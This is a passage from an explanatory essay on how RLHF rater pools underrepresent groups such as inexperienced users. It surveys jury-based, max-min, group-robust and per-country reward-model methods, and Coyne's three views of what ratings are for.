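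The model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that ignores who the rater is. When the model was given raters' traits but not their ID numbers, its error was 0.81. Most of the improvement came from identifying the particular rater, which fits what Orlikowski and colleagues found. A jury of beginners therefore needs ratings from actual beginners, not just a description of them.

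Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Non-White people's share of the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times their share of the original rater pool, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment can't show whether those changes were improvements, because that depends on who ought to decide what is toxic.

The system also prevents a developer from selecting a group with too few raters to fill the seats repeatedly with different people. The developer has to collect more data instead. Other evaluators could copy this safeguard.

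*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the jury idea to reward models. Its system learns a few reward functions and represents each rater's preferences as a mixture of them, training with the usual penalty for wrongly predicting a rater's choices. One function might favour thorough answers and another plain ones, with Daniel's mixture giving more weight to the first and Rosa's to the second. But the system can learn Rosa's mixture only from choices she has made.

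### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* and group robust preference optimization train the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, without requiring the developer to set each group's influence.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a proof that a single pooled reward must fail a small group with unusual preferences. With two groups, the underlying arithmetic is simple:

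pooled error for a group = (1 − its share of the records) × the gap between the groups

In the phone-storage example, inexperienced users supply 5% of the records, and the groups' win rates for A are 50 points apart. The error is 0.95 × 50, or 47.5 points, which is the difference between the pooled win rate of 67.5% and the inexperienced users' 20%.

To test this, GPT-4 played raters with opposite tastes. One group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two:

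| Simple-answer raters for each PhD-level rater | Accuracy for simple-answer raters | Accuracy for PhD-level raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the PhD-level raters were outnumbered two to one, the reward model predicted their choices no better than chance. In a real rater pool, people who need simple answers would more likely be the minority.

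*MaxMin-RLHF* avoids pooling by training a reward model for each group. It doesn't have to know who belongs where. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models on their assigned raters, and repeats. With GPT-4's raters, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, though real beginners would hardly disagree with other people so neatly. The method then trains the assistant to maximise:

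lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the starting model

Chakraborty and colleagues compared *MaxMin-RLHF* with training on pooled rewards, using three pairs of simulated groups. When the majority was ten times as large as the minority, assistants trained on pooled rewards won only 45–46% of comparisons with the original model when judged by the minority's standards. *MaxMin-RLHF* assistants won 56–60%, and they did slightly better for the majority too. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4 was also the judge and there were only 50 test requests, but the minority gained in all three pairs.

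The majority won't always come out ahead. In the phone-storage example, suppose the reward is the share of people who get the answer they would choose, and ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

| What the assistant writes | Experienced users satisfied | Inexperienced users satisfied | Average for the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Always B | 30% | 80% | 55% |
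| A half the time, B half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Protecting the worst-off group doesn't automatically protect Rosa. Maximising the lowest figure leads to the last row, which is much better for inexperienced people than always writing A, but worse for them than always writing B. This is because experienced users would be the worst-off group if the assistant always wrote B.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar principle without a separate reward model. They train the assistant directly on preference pairs, and minimise:

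highest average penalty of any group

The algorithm does this by shifting weight during training towards groups whose choices the assistant predicts badly:

new weight = old weight × exp(step size × penalty)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two equally large groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their penalties stay at 0.4 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.1. After ten average rounds, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. In practice, the second group's penalty should fall as the assistant learns from that group, which slows the shift.

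In experiments with artificial data, ordinary weighting by group size helped when the groups differed only in size. When they were equally large but one was harder to learn from, this weighting made no difference, but the robust method still helped.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on human data, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one. Compared with ordinary training, their method improved results for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap between countries. However, the test used Gemma-2B, a small model from 2024, and did not include human ratings of how helpful AI answers were.

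The method also adds the group's identity to each request so that the assistant can follow that country's preferences. For Rosa, the request would have to identify her as a beginner, and people rarely mention that. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-off can lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances the two, but someone still has to choose its value.

### A separate reward model for each group

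If groups want different things, a developer can give each its own reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with PRISM's raters from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

They begin with a general reward model. For each country, they discard the records in which this model already agrees with the rater, since those contain little that is specific to the country. They then train a copy of the model on the remaining records, using the usual penalty multiplied by a weight:

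W = exp((r₊ − r₋) / β), but never more than 1

Here r₊ is the general model's score for the answer the rater chose, r₋ is its score for the rejected answer, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β = 1, when the general model scores the chosen answer one point below the rejected one, the weight is 0.37. At three points below, it is 0.05.

A choice that strongly contradicts the general model may be a mistake or favour a harmful answer. Some answers were clearly bad, including one that contained stray computer code.

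Using a small reward model from OpenAssistant, the researchers measured how often each version predicted the choices of other raters from the same country. The general model averaged 58.6%. Ordinary retraining on each country's records raised this to 62.1%, and the full method raised it to 62.7% before the researchers tuned its settings. Accuracy rose most for Mexico, from 51.6% to 67.7%. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, ordinary retraining reached 62.9% and the full method reached 61.4%. A version that kept all the records and only weighted them reached 63.0%.

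So most of the average gain with the smaller model came from having a country's own records, and the weighting added little. The weighting could even harm beginners. If the general model strongly favours the portal answer about the bus pass and Rosa chooses the ticket office, her choice looks like an error and gets almost no weight, though it may be the kind of judgement the rater pool lacked.

No one in these studies tried digital experience as a group:

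| Study | Source of the judgements | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Eckman and colleagues | Simulated labels based on real ones | Lenient and strict |
| Gordon and colleagues | Paid raters of online comments | Gender, race and politics in the moderators' juries; the data also had age and education |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-4 and automatic rules | Opposite tastes, such as simple and PhD-level answers |
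| Ramesh and colleagues | Survey respondents, and artificial data | Five countries |
| Oh and colleagues | PRISM raters | Seven countries |

PRISM would be a good place to start because a researcher could train separately on the original ratings from the hundred or so PRISM-X participants who were new to language models at the time.

### Why should the missing people be in the pool?

Reweighting and retraining can give a group more influence, but they can't determine how much it should have, which depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three purposes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*: extension, evidence and authority.

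On the extension view, raters apply the developer's standards to more answers than the developer could read. InstructGPT worked largely this way, since OpenAI selected raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. Coyne argues that, on this view, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced because raters were never supposed to represent anyone but the developer.

When raters serve as evidence, they help the developer learn a fact, such as whether an answer contains an error, or learn what a community prefers. When they serve as an authority, they have a right to influence the assistant because they stand for the public, somewhat like a small legislature. The developer then has a reason to follow their decision even when it disagrees with them.

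Each view leads to a different rater pool:

| Purpose of ratings | Who belongs in the pool | Can weighting replace missing people? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | There may be nobody to replace |
| Evidence about facts | People in a position to know, with varied experience | No, because the missing people may know things that nobody in the pool does |
| Evidence about preferences | A sample that mirrors the population | Yes, if the few who were sampled resemble the rest |
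| Authority | A random, representative draw from the public | Doubtful, because people with no chance of selection had no say |

The last column applies Coyne's argument to weighting, which he mentions only briefly. Giving 25 survey-takers ten votes each might produce a good estimate of what beginners prefer. But it is hard to see why those 25 people should have the right to decide for Rosa, who could never have been one of them.

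Coyne thinks a company's interest in its own product and reputation is a reason for extension on matters of style and helpfulness. That seems right for tone, since a company can reasonably decide that its assistant should sound cheerful. But whether Rosa can renew her bus pass with a particular answer is a fact that the company's preferences can't change. She and other beginners are the best source of evidence about where the instructions fail.

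To find out where users get stuck, a pool needs variety more than correct proportions. If four out of ten beginners get stuck on the word "upload", an evaluator who watches six beginners has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one get stuck. Estimating what share of the public prefers each answer would take hundreds of people.

The views are also closer in practice than they first appear. Coyne notes that a developer may itself want to track an outside standard, and should then choose raters who are good at tracking it. A company that sincerely wants its assistant to work for everyone therefore needs beginners in the pool, even if it sees raters only as an extension of its own judgement.

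Mixing the purposes carelessly can defeat all of them. If a developer recruits beginners to learn what confuses them, then removes those who disagree with its staff, it discards the evidence it paid to collect. Coyne also warns against presenting ratings as the public's decision while the company keeps control, because this makes the company look less responsible for the results than it is.

His main recommendation is to replace the single overall judgement with separate ratings for each quality, made by raters suited to judge it. For the bus-pass answer, the company could choose the tone, someone could check the fee and opening hours with the bus company, and beginners could show whether they can follow the steps. This still leaves the problem of combining the ratings. If the bus company wants three warnings in the answer and beginners stop reading after the first, someone has to decide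 which matters more, which again raises Coyne's question about who should have that authority.
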